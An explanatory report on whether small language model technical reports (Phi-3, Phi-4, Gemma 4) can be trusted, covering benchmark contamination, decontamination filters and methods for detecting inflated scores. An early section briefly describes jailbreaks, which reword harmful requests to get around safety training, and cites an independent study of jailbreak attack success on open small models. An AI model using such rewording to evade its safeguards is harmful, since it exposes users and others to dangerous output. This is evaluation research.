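# Reliability of Capability and Safety Claims in Small Language Model Technical Reports

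## What do technical reports for small language models claim?

A small language model (SLM) is a language model small enough to run on a phone or a laptop. Like larger models, it produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Companies that release SLMs usually publish a technical report describing the model's design, training and test results. These reports often claim that the model scores far higher than its size would suggest, and that safety training has made it decline harmful requests.

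There is no fixed size limit for a small language model (SLM). Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, surveyed models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. They chose that upper limit because 7-billion-parameter models still ran mostly in the cloud in September 2024, and they warned that it could change as devices gained memory. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines an SLM as a model that runs on a common consumer device quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. The term usually refers to models under 5 billion, but some developers apply it to larger ones. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, present Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4 as an advance in small language models. A model's size can also depend on which parameters are counted. Google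 DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the family's smallest member, E2B, at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of about 5 billion, because much of the total is in lookup tables that take up storage but need little computation.

The main attraction of a small model is that it can run on the user's device, so private data can stay there. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, cuts the memory a model needs. In Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini takes up about 1.8 gigabytes with 4-bit weights and runs offline on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens a second. By 2026, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from several makers could run 4-bit models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters. Small models also cost less to serve. *Small Language Models are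 the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

Running a model offline on a phone has safety drawbacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He et al., 2026) points out that a company can trace calls to its servers much more easily than misuse of an offline model, and that a phone has little spare capacity for a separate content filter. This leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard.

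### How developers train a small model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. Microsoft pretrained phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens of filtered web pages and synthetic text written by other language models. The resulting base model has absorbed a good deal of knowledge but only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

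Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts the base model for conversation by continuing its training on prompts paired with good responses. Phi-3's SFT data included examples of mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation and safety. A typical safety example pairs a harmful prompt with a polite refusal.

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was after SFT. For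 each pair, it calculates how much the log-probability of each response has risen relative to that copy, then adjusts the weights to increase the preferred response's gain relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most effect on the update. Developers can use DPO for safety as well as style. When training Phi-3, Microsoft used unwanted outputs as the rejected responses to steer the model away from them.

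Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, scores the model's output (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). Some recent models, such as Gemma 4, also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, uses "instruct" for any model trained beyond the pretraining stage; the other common name is "instruction-tuned". Base and instruct models can need different tests. Abdin and colleagues note that pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so on some benchmarks they compared the probabilities that the base version of phi-4 assigned to the possible answers, and on others they put worked examples in the prompt to show it the answer format. Wang and colleagues excluded base models from their safety study because these models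 handle chat badly and have had no safety training to test.

### How a test becomes a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, the task is to give a short answer, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. MMLU, which SLM developers quote most prominently, is a multiple-choice test across 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

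Testers commonly score multiple-choice questions either by letting the model write a reply and extracting the letter, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option and taking the highest as its choice. Free-response questions require more processing. The software has to find the final answer, sometimes within a page of reasoning, and compare it with the key. For code, it runs the program against tests. Where no key exists, as with an essay, a person or another language model grades the text. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 17.1% used a language model as grader.

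The evaluation protocol is everything besides the model that determines a score: the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples before the question (a "5-shot" test has five), the sampling settings, the method of extracting the answer and the scoring rule. A harness is the software that applies the protocol. The protocol also includes the chat template, which is the format that separates the user's turn from the model's. Phi-3's template has one special marker before the question, another after it, and a third where the reply should begin. Instruct models learn to converse in such a format, so omitting it tests the model under conditions it was not trained for.

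Safety tests use other measures because there is seldom a correct answer to match. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. An over-refusal is a refusal of a safe prompt, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Reports should give the over-refusal rate alongside the refusal rate, because a model that declined every prompt would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that draw a response scored as harmful, whether the tester asks plainly or uses a jailbreak, which rewords the request to get around the safety training.

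When there are thousands of responses to label, researchers usually use a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that reads each response and assigns a verdict. Wang and colleagues used a classifier built on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, which labels safe responses 0 and unsafe ones 1. Other judges have a third label for ambiguous responses, which are neither clearly harmful nor clearly refusals. Small models produce many of these because they sometimes answer in loops or garbled fragments. Because of these ambiguous responses, the refusal rate and attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%.

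### Reports, model cards and independent evaluations

A model card is shorter than a technical report and accompanies the downloadable model. Google DeepMind published both for Gemma 4. The card has sample code, recommended sampling settings, intended uses and known limitations, while the report covers architecture, hardware and training in more detail. Most of the benchmark figures are identical, and both documents state in nearly the same words that the models produced "minimal policy violations", without giving a rate. Because the same company wrote both, their agreement is not independent confirmation of the results.

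An independent evaluation is done by people who had no part in building the model. Wang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, tested 12 jailbreak methods on 59 SLMs from 15 model families, using the same 70 harmful questions each time. They could do this because the developers had released the weights. Barolo (2026) stresses in *From Tokens To Agents* that releasing a model's weights does not mean releasing its training data, so outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves but may be unable to look up what it learned from.

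### Two claims from the Phi-3 report

On capability, Microsoft wrote that the overall performance of phi-3-mini "rivals that of models such as Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5", and cited 69% on MMLU among its evidence. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT, and Mixtral has about 45 billion parameters, roughly twelve times as many as phi-3-mini. In the full results table, the MMLU scores are 68.8 for phi-3-mini, 70.5 for Mixtral and 71.4 for GPT-3.5. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, phi-3-mini scored 69.7, ahead of Mixtral (66.8) and behind GPT-3.5 (72.8). "Rivals" is a fair description of those averages, but the gaps on some individual benchmarks are wide. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, phi-3-mini scored 64.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8. Microsoft acknowledged that a model of this size cannot store much factual knowledge.

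Microsoft reported a "significant decrease of harmful response rates" after safety alignment, its name for the part of fine-tuning and preference optimisation devoted to safety. An internal red team, whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, repeatedly attacked the model, and the developers turned the findings into more training data. The quoted claim describes only a change in the rate, which could still be high after a large drop if it started high enough.

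Developers still make both capability and safety claims. Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that Gemma 4 E2B "roughly matches" the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, and that the whole Gemma 4 family improved on safety while keeping unjustified refusals low.

Such claims are reliable to the extent that the results behind them are reproducible, valid and general.

A result is reproducible if another team, working with the same model, gets the same number within noise. To do that, the team needs the whole protocol. Microsoft ran every model in the Phi-3 comparison through one pipeline, but the prompts were part of an internal tool. Abdin and colleagues used OpenAI's public simple-evals framework for much of the phi-4 table, citing reproducibility. Judging what counts as noise takes statistics, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates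 or statistical tests for comparing results. Red-team findings are harder to reproduce because the conversations depend on who conducts them. An outsider would want at least the transcripts and the labelling rule.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability or behaviour named in the claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can give reproducible scores while covering too little of its subject. A score of 69% on MMLU is direct evidence of how well a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, but only indirect evidence of "overall performance", which is why Microsoft offered other benchmarks too. A low rate of harmful responses is also open to another explanation, since a small model may fail to give dangerous instructions simply because it does not know them.

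A result is general if it holds outside the developer's own test. A general capability result holds for new questions and other reasonable prompts, and a general safety result holds for topics and attacks that the developer's red team did not try. The best-known reason a capability score fails to generalize is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data. The Phi-3 team trained on data shaped by its red team's feedback and then reported the same red team's before-and-after figures, so some of the safety improvement may be specific to that red team's methods.

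### Who relies on these reports

Deployers, who put models into products, use the reports to draw up a shortlist. Benchmark tables may be a weaker guide to that choice than they seem. *Less Is More* (2026) is a case study of a mobile app that needed short game hints about known words, a seemingly easy task. The small models were much less reliable at simple structured output than experience with cloud models would suggest. They could wrap their output in stray formatting marks, translate the field names that the app's code expected, or break off partway through a response, and the developers had to work around these failures. Microsoft itself advises anyone building on Phi-3 to evaluate it for their specific use.

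Safety researchers read these reports to choose which models to test. Small open models suit them because they run on inexpensive equipment. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that take images as well as text, scored seven small models on one laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. But a study of refusals needs a model that has learned to refuse, and before the first experiment the developer's report may be the only evidence of whether it has. If the report overstates how well the model learned to refuse, a low refusal rate could come from weak safety training or from a mistake in the researcher's own setup, and the researcher can't tell which from the rate alone.

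## How does test material get into training, and how much does it raise a score?

Developers can contaminate training data without intending to cheat, because the text they collect in bulk includes test questions. The model may then answer those questions from memory.

### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test material to get into training is through a copy on the web. Abdin and colleagues note that variants of some test sets are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and that the makers of tests such as MMLU often took their questions from the web. A crawler can therefore pick up an MMLU question from its original source rather than from the benchmark. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, searched 100 billion tokens of educational web pages for about 44,000 questions from seven benchmarks.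 Most had no significant overlap with the pages, but some questions from MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy (a school science test) appeared almost word for word. The overlapping text didn't always include the answer. BoolQ, for example, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and often the web page contained only the passage.

Paraphrases are harder to spot. In MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with its own training set, one training question asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and a test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found 79 such pairs, covering 1.6% of the test. They also found rephrasings of 15.4% of the test in MathInstruct, a fine-tuning collection that draws on MATH. Translated test questions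 have the same effect, since a model that knows both languages can use an answer learned in one to respond in the other.

Synthetic data can contain paraphrased test questions even when the developer didn't ask for them. A large model that has seen a benchmark may closely paraphrase one of its questions when asked for training exercises. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 coding tasks that an OpenAI model generated. Yang and colleagues found that it contains rephrasings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. Some of these matches may be coincidental, but they affect the score in the same way. One is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise in any beginner's course.

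This route matters for the Phi models because Microsoft relies heavily on synthetic text to train them. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues took passages from web pages, books and code, which they called "seeds", and had language models rewrite them as exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. If a seed contains a test question, the resulting exercise may paraphrase that question. The pretraining mixture was as follows.

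| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources (papers, books) | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The many passes over synthetic text were deliberate. In smaller trial runs, repeating the synthetic text 12 times gave a higher MMLU score than repeating it 4 times and using fresh web pages for the rest of the training.

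Question banks are a more direct risk. Abdin and colleagues collected tens of millions of problems with solutions from public websites, existing datasets and outside suppliers, after finding that questions written by people improved the model much more than synthetic ones. Test makers draw on the same exams and competitions, so a collection this large is likely to include some test questions. Many of the problems lacked a reliable solution, so the team used a model to generate several answers to each and kept the most common one. A test question collected without its answer can therefore still enter the training data with the correct one.

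### How n-gram decontamination works

Developers try to find and remove test material before training, a step called decontamination. They usually search for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a training text shares with a test question. Phi-4's report describes its procedure, which covered 20 benchmarks, in unusual detail.

The software extracts every run of 13 consecutive words from a training text. It marks the text as contaminated if any run also occurs in a test question, unless that run is on a list of common phrases. The list is necessary because unrelated multiple-choice questions often share strings of options such as "true, true; false, false; true, false".

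If no 13-word run matches, the software searches again for 7-word runs. For each test question, it counts the shared runs and divides by the number of runs in the training text or in the question, whichever is smaller. It takes the highest ratio across the questions. The text counts as a partial match if that ratio is above one threshold, and as contaminated if it is above a higher one. Abdin and colleagues don't give the thresholds, so an outsider can't rerun the filter exactly.

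In one real match, a question from a public collection of math word problems described a boat crew whose average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces a rower who weighs 53 kg. It gave the new man's weight as 71 kg and asked for the number of rowers. A question in AGIEval, a benchmark built from exams, described the same boat but gave the number of rowers as 10 and asked for the new man's weight. The filter caught the training text because both questions contain the 13-word run "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new". The match counts as contamination even though the questions differ, because the training version contains the answer to the test version.

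This method misses paraphrases. For example, an invented test question might read, "A baker packs 48 rolls into boxes that hold 6 rolls each and sells every box for 4 dollars. How much money does she earn?" The training data might contain, "Boxes at a bakery fit half a dozen rolls. If 48 rolls fill them and each box costs $4, what are the takings?" The numbers, the steps and the answer (32 dollars) are the same. But the longest run of words they share is "48 rolls", so a filter that looks for shared runs of seven or thirteen words would mark the training text as clean.

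Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are "not effective against all scenarios, including rephrasing". This weakness is serious for a model trained mainly on rewritten and synthetic text, because rewriting breaks up the long runs of matching words that these methods look for. Partly for this reason, they also tested phi-4 on a math competition held after they had collected the training data.

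Yang and colleagues tested 10-word matching on three MMLU subjects, and it caught none of the rephrased or translated questions. Their alternative uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find the training items closest in meaning to each test question, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same question in other words. On the same rephrased and translated questions, it had an F1 score of at least 0.94, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. However, the developer has to create embeddings for the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation for trillions of tokens.

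The list of 20 benchmarks also omits SimpleQA, DROP, IFEval, LiveBench and MGSM, all of which appear in phi-4's main results table. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, so filtering against the English originals would not find it. The omissions don't seem to have helped phi-4 much, since Abdin and colleagues name SimpleQA, DROP and IFEval as its three weakest results.

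Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's decontamination in one sentence, saying that the team filtered the data "to decontaminate benchmarks" and to reduce unsafe output and recitation. It doesn't name the benchmarks, describe the matching method or say how much text was removed, so readers can't judge whether the filter is better or worse than phi-4's. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests in Gemma 4's results table, were already public by January 2025, when the pretraining data ends.

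### How many points a leak adds

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a test's questions. It answers a fraction a1 of those correctly and a fraction a0 of the others. If the leaked questions are otherwise no easier than the rest, then

score = (1 − c) × a0 + c × a1 = a0 + c(a1 − a0).

The last term is the inflation. For a model that would score 60% without the leak, memorising 10% of the questions and getting 95% of those right adds 0.10 × 35 = 3.5 points, for a score of 63.5%. The same leak adds only 1.5 points for a model that would otherwise score 80%. The inflation is larger for weaker models, which is one reason to look harder at surprising scores from small models. A 3.5-point gain is larger than the 2.6-point gap between phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

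Deliberately leaking a test into training shows how large a1 can get. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on rephrased versions of whole test sets, so c was effectively 1. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. Training it on a Chinese translation of MMLU instead raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, above the 67.0% the paper gives for GPT-4. These results show that training on a paraphrase can raise a score nearly as much as training on the original question. They don't show how much an accidental leak adds, because the models are old and the exposure was extreme, with 16 passes over the rephrased questions for MMLU.

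In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model with a smaller dose of leaked test data. (This is a different team from the one that ran the jailbreak tests described earlier.) They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out long reasoning. One trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% across six mathematics and science benchmarks. The other trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in total, and averaged 53.3%. The leak added about 11 points, even though the contaminated version trained on fewer examples.

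The gain varied by benchmark. The score on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on AMC 2023, an easier one, stayed at 77.5%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, had a higher average than either, at 61.2%, but the contaminated copy, whose training included a few thousand leaked examples, still beat it on two of the six benchmarks.

### Do models forget what leaked?

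In both of those experiments, the leaks came during fine-tuning, near the end of a model's training. A question that a crawler picks up is more likely to appear partway through pretraining, with trillions of tokens left. Bordt and colleagues studied that case by training models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted test questions at random points in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each, and withheld 10,000 others. The effect of the leak is the difference in accuracy between the inserted and withheld questions.

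They measured the length of training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. At one Chinchilla, leaks had a large effect. The 1.6-billion-parameter model correctly answered 52.1% of withheld questions, 67.6% of those it had seen 4 times and 95.4% of those it had seen 144 times. By the formula, a leak of a tenth of the test would add 1.6 points to the score after 4 exposures and 4.3 after 144.

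The effect shrank with longer training. A 124-million-parameter model that saw questions 12 times, spread across its training, had an 18-point advantage on them at two Chinchilla and no measurable advantage at 15. In another run, the researchers inserted all the questions between the first and second Chinchilla, then continued training on clean data. After about five more Chinchilla, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen.

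The 144-exposure result comes only from that very small model, but a test on a larger one is consistent with it. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After they resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

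By this measure, developers train today's small models for a very long time. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, so one Chinchilla is 76 billion tokens, and it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 43 Chinchilla. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, was trained for about 36 Chinchilla. Both are well beyond the range in which the experimental models forgot test questions. A test question that appeared a few times early in pretraining has probably had little effect on either model's score.

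The reassurance is weaker for leaks that come late, because fewer training steps remain in which the model can forget them. Models forget partly because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. The direct contribution of an old update therefore shrinks by the product of these factors over all later steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product would imply, so Bordt and colleagues treat it as a rough upper limit on what remains.

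The phi-4 report gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 5,760 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is enough to estimate how much of an update survives weight decay. If the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the final model would retain at most about 0.2% of an update from the start of pretraining, 20% of one from the midpoint and 94% of one made with a tenth of the run left. The real figures are probably lower, but late data has far less time to fade.

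Training after pretraining would not have done much to remove the effect of leaked test questions. Abdin and colleagues next trained phi-4 on 250 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. That is less than one Chinchilla, at a tenth of the earlier peak learning rate, and 70% of it was data from the pretraining stage. In the experiment with the 124-million-parameter model, the effect of every leak was still visible after one further Chinchilla of fresh data. Supervised fine-tuning then used only about 8 billion tokens, so almost no training would have followed a test question that got in at that stage.

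Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether further training removes the score gain from a leak during fine-tuning. They leaked half of each benchmark, which raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. After four more passes of fine-tuning on clean data, the average was 47.5%. After a short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems, it was 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the leak. These findings are compatible with the pretraining results because the later training here was tiny by comparison. It was also much closer to what happens in practice at the end of a small model's training.

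Models may also forget leaked test questions less completely when their training data repeats. When Bordt and colleagues replaced new text with the same 100 million tokens, used repeatedly, forgetting stopped before the effect of the leak had disappeared. They also found that models retained questions best when the exposures were spread evenly through training. Phi-4's synthetic data closely fits that pattern, since the model went through it 13.8 times. Only about 3.3 trillion of its 10 trillion training tokens were distinct, so the new material amounted to 12 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size, rather than 36.

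Even so, 12 evenly spread exposures had no measurable effect on the 124-million-parameter model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so repetition alone doesn't show that phi-4's scores are inflated. Paraphrases are a larger uncertainty. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies, partly because they thought their models were too small to benefit much from reworded questions. A 14-billion-parameter model can benefit from them, and nobody has shown that it forgets paraphrases as quickly as exact copies.

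### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on material that resembles the test but contains none of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task", and argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that it distorts evaluation. If one model was trained on thousands of four-option science questions and another was not, a gap between their scores may reflect familiarity with the format as much as knowledge of science. No decontamination filter would remove these questions, because they differ from the ones in the test.

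Training on clean examples can raise a score more than a leak does. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged about 27% on the six benchmarks that Wang, Li and colleagues used. Training on 15,000 clean examples raised that to 42.5%, a gain of 15 points, compared with the 11 that came from adding the tests themselves. The model did get better at solving problems of this kind, but the 15-point gain doesn't measure how much it improved at anything else.

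Phi-4 had a lot of such practice. After supervised fine-tuning, Abdin and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For the first round, they searched the model's answers for "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply change the chance of reaching the correct answer, and trained the model to prefer the helpful token at that point. Of about 250,000 pairs, 53% came from multiple-choice questions and another 31% from mathematics. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of complete responses, with GPT-4o rating each response for accuracy, style and detail. The report gives scores at each stage.

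| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After first DPO round | After judge-guided round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 75.5 |

The first round raised scores on all three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA), including an 8-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Better reasoning or better exam technique could explain these gains, and the table can't separate the two. The score on MATH, which isn't multiple-choice, rose by 3.4 points, so at least some of the improvement went beyond choosing between options.

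The judge-guided round is easier to interpret. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, and a GPT-4 model grades the responses. Training phi-4 toward responses that one GPT-4 model rated highly raised its score from another by almost 9 points, while its MMLU and MATH scores hardly changed. Abdin and colleagues note that this stage is particularly useful for the benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. Some users may also prefer the new style of answer, but the ArenaHard gain is weak evidence of that, because the training and test judges come from the same family and may favor the same kinds of answers.

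The score on DROP, a reading test in which software compares short answers with a key, fell by more than 10 points in the same round. A likely explanation is that the judge rewarded fuller responses, which the scoring software handled badly, although the report doesn't test this. Abdin and colleagues say only that the DROP score does not accurately reflect the model's performance. In a separate run with only the second DPO round, the score fell from 82.8 to 71.8, which supports the link with the judge.

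Microsoft's choice of when to stop training therefore changed which claims it could make about phi-4. One training round before release, phi-4 scored 86.1 on DROP, against 80.9 for GPT-4o, and trailed GPT-4o mini by nearly 10 points on ArenaHard. The released model trails GPT-4o by more than 5 points on DROP and is within a point of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ArenaHard.

Abdin and colleagues also used benchmarks to help choose the pretraining mixture. They trained trial models on different blends and compared them on eight public benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. Choosing data by its effect on a test slightly inflates the final score on that test, even if no question leaks. The bias is probably small here, because the team passed over two blends with more synthetic text that averaged 0.8 and 0.4 points higher. They chose one with more web text, which the model needed for factual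 knowledge.

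## How can an outsider tell whether a reported score is inflated?

Without the training data for phi-4 or Gemma 4, an outsider has to look for signs of inflation in how the models behave. If a model does much worse on new questions of the same kind as the benchmark's, or can recite the benchmark's questions, its published score is probably too high.

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

The most direct check is to write a new version of the benchmark and compare models' scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems all written by people without help from a language model.

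The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. Each writer therefore saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers. The team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one, which cut 2,108 candidates to 1,419. After a further quality check, the team discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models.

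Three checks suggest that GSM1k is well matched to GSM8K. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set with four GSM8K problems, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests.

Many newer models did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems in almost every size and release, and Gemma and Yi showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

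A small drop in one model's score is weak evidence of inflation. If a model solves about 60% of the problems, its scores on two tests of this size can differ by up to about 4 points by chance. A consistent drop across a whole family of models is much stronger evidence.

To see whether memorisation explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives r² = 0.36, which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but the analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. Either way, most of the variation in the drops has some other explanation.

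Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability and had almost no drop, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also cause a drop by training on material similar to the test, or by using benchmark scores to choose the final version of a model.

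A model whose score drops a lot on new problems may still be able to do mathematics. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times the parameters. Phi-2 could not have memorised the new problems, so its score on them is good evidence of ability. The drop matters more for close comparisons between models. For example, Phi-4 leads Qwen 2.5 14B by 4.8 points on MATH, and an inflation of 6 points would be enough to create that lead.

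The GSM1k results date from mid-2024 and cover Phi-3 models but not phi-4 or Gemma 4. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of those two. Rerunning GSM1k might no longer reveal inflated scores, because the team promised to publish the questions by June 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a reasoning test designed to resist contamination, covers some later small models. Phi-3-mini scored 22.3% overall, Phi-4-mini 31.8% and Qwen3-4B 58.6%. Readers can use these scores to compare the models, but not to measure how far any published score is inflated, because BeyondBench isn't a matched copy of an older benchmark.

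### Predicting a score from similar tests

Even a carefully rebuilt benchmark may be slightly harder or easier than the original. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes a statistical test that corrects for this difference. It also redefines contamination, counting a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause. A developer can therefore contaminate a model by choosing its final version based on benchmark scores, even if no test questions leaked. A model that trained on some test questions but gained nothing from them doesn't count as contaminated.

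The tester first chooses a reference benchmark that resembles the original, then runs about 20 other models on both. The next step is to fit a smooth curve, H, that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference. The estimated inflation of model M is

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M)),

where S is the score on the original and S_ref the score on the reference. Suppose M scores 60% on the reference, and the curve shows that models at that level usually score 37% on the original. If M actually scores 72% on the original, δ is 35 points. A difficult reference benchmark doesn't count against M, because it lowers the other models' scores too.

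To judge whether δ could be due to chance, the tester computes a p-value by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of both the questions and the comparison models.

The reference benchmark determines what the test can detect. If a model does badly on reworded versions of the same questions, it has probably memorised their wording. If it handles the rewording but does badly on new questions in the same style, it has learned those particular problems. A low score on a different benchmark for the same skill is the least serious result and may only reflect a difference in format.

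Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 that they had contaminated on purpose. With new questions as the reference, it detected 98% of them, and its estimates were close to the true inflation (r² = 0.94). The one it missed had a score inflated by about 5 points, so the method can miss contamination that has a modest effect. Reworded questions were a less sensitive reference, detecting 89% of the models trained on the exact questions and, on GSM8K, missing those that had trained on them only once.

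The method also detected inflation in some released small models. Using new questions as the reference, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that the GSM8K score was 5.4 points too high for Qwen-1.5-4B and 8.3 points too high for Mistral-7B-v0.1. They estimated inflation of about 9 points for three 7-billion-parameter models at the top of a public leaderboard. They suggest that selection may explain those three, since thousands of models compete on that leaderboard and developers often use benchmark scores to guide tuning.

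The estimates for the Phi models are far larger, at 36.4 points for Phi-2 and 16.3 for Phi-3-mini, but they are weak evidence of a leak because they come from comparing GSM8K with a different benchmark, MathQA. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while the MathQA test requires it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this particularly disadvantages small models trained to reason step by step.

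Using new GSM8K-style questions, Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant inflation for either Phi model, which seems to conflict with the family's drop on GSM1k. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote ConStat's new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that a model probably finds its own questions easier. According to Abdin and colleagues, earlier Phi models learned largely from GPT-4, so they may have had some of the same advantage. The comparison models' scores may also have been inflated. ConStat measures inflation relative to other models, so it can't detect a leak that raised all their scores equally.

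### Looking for memorised questions

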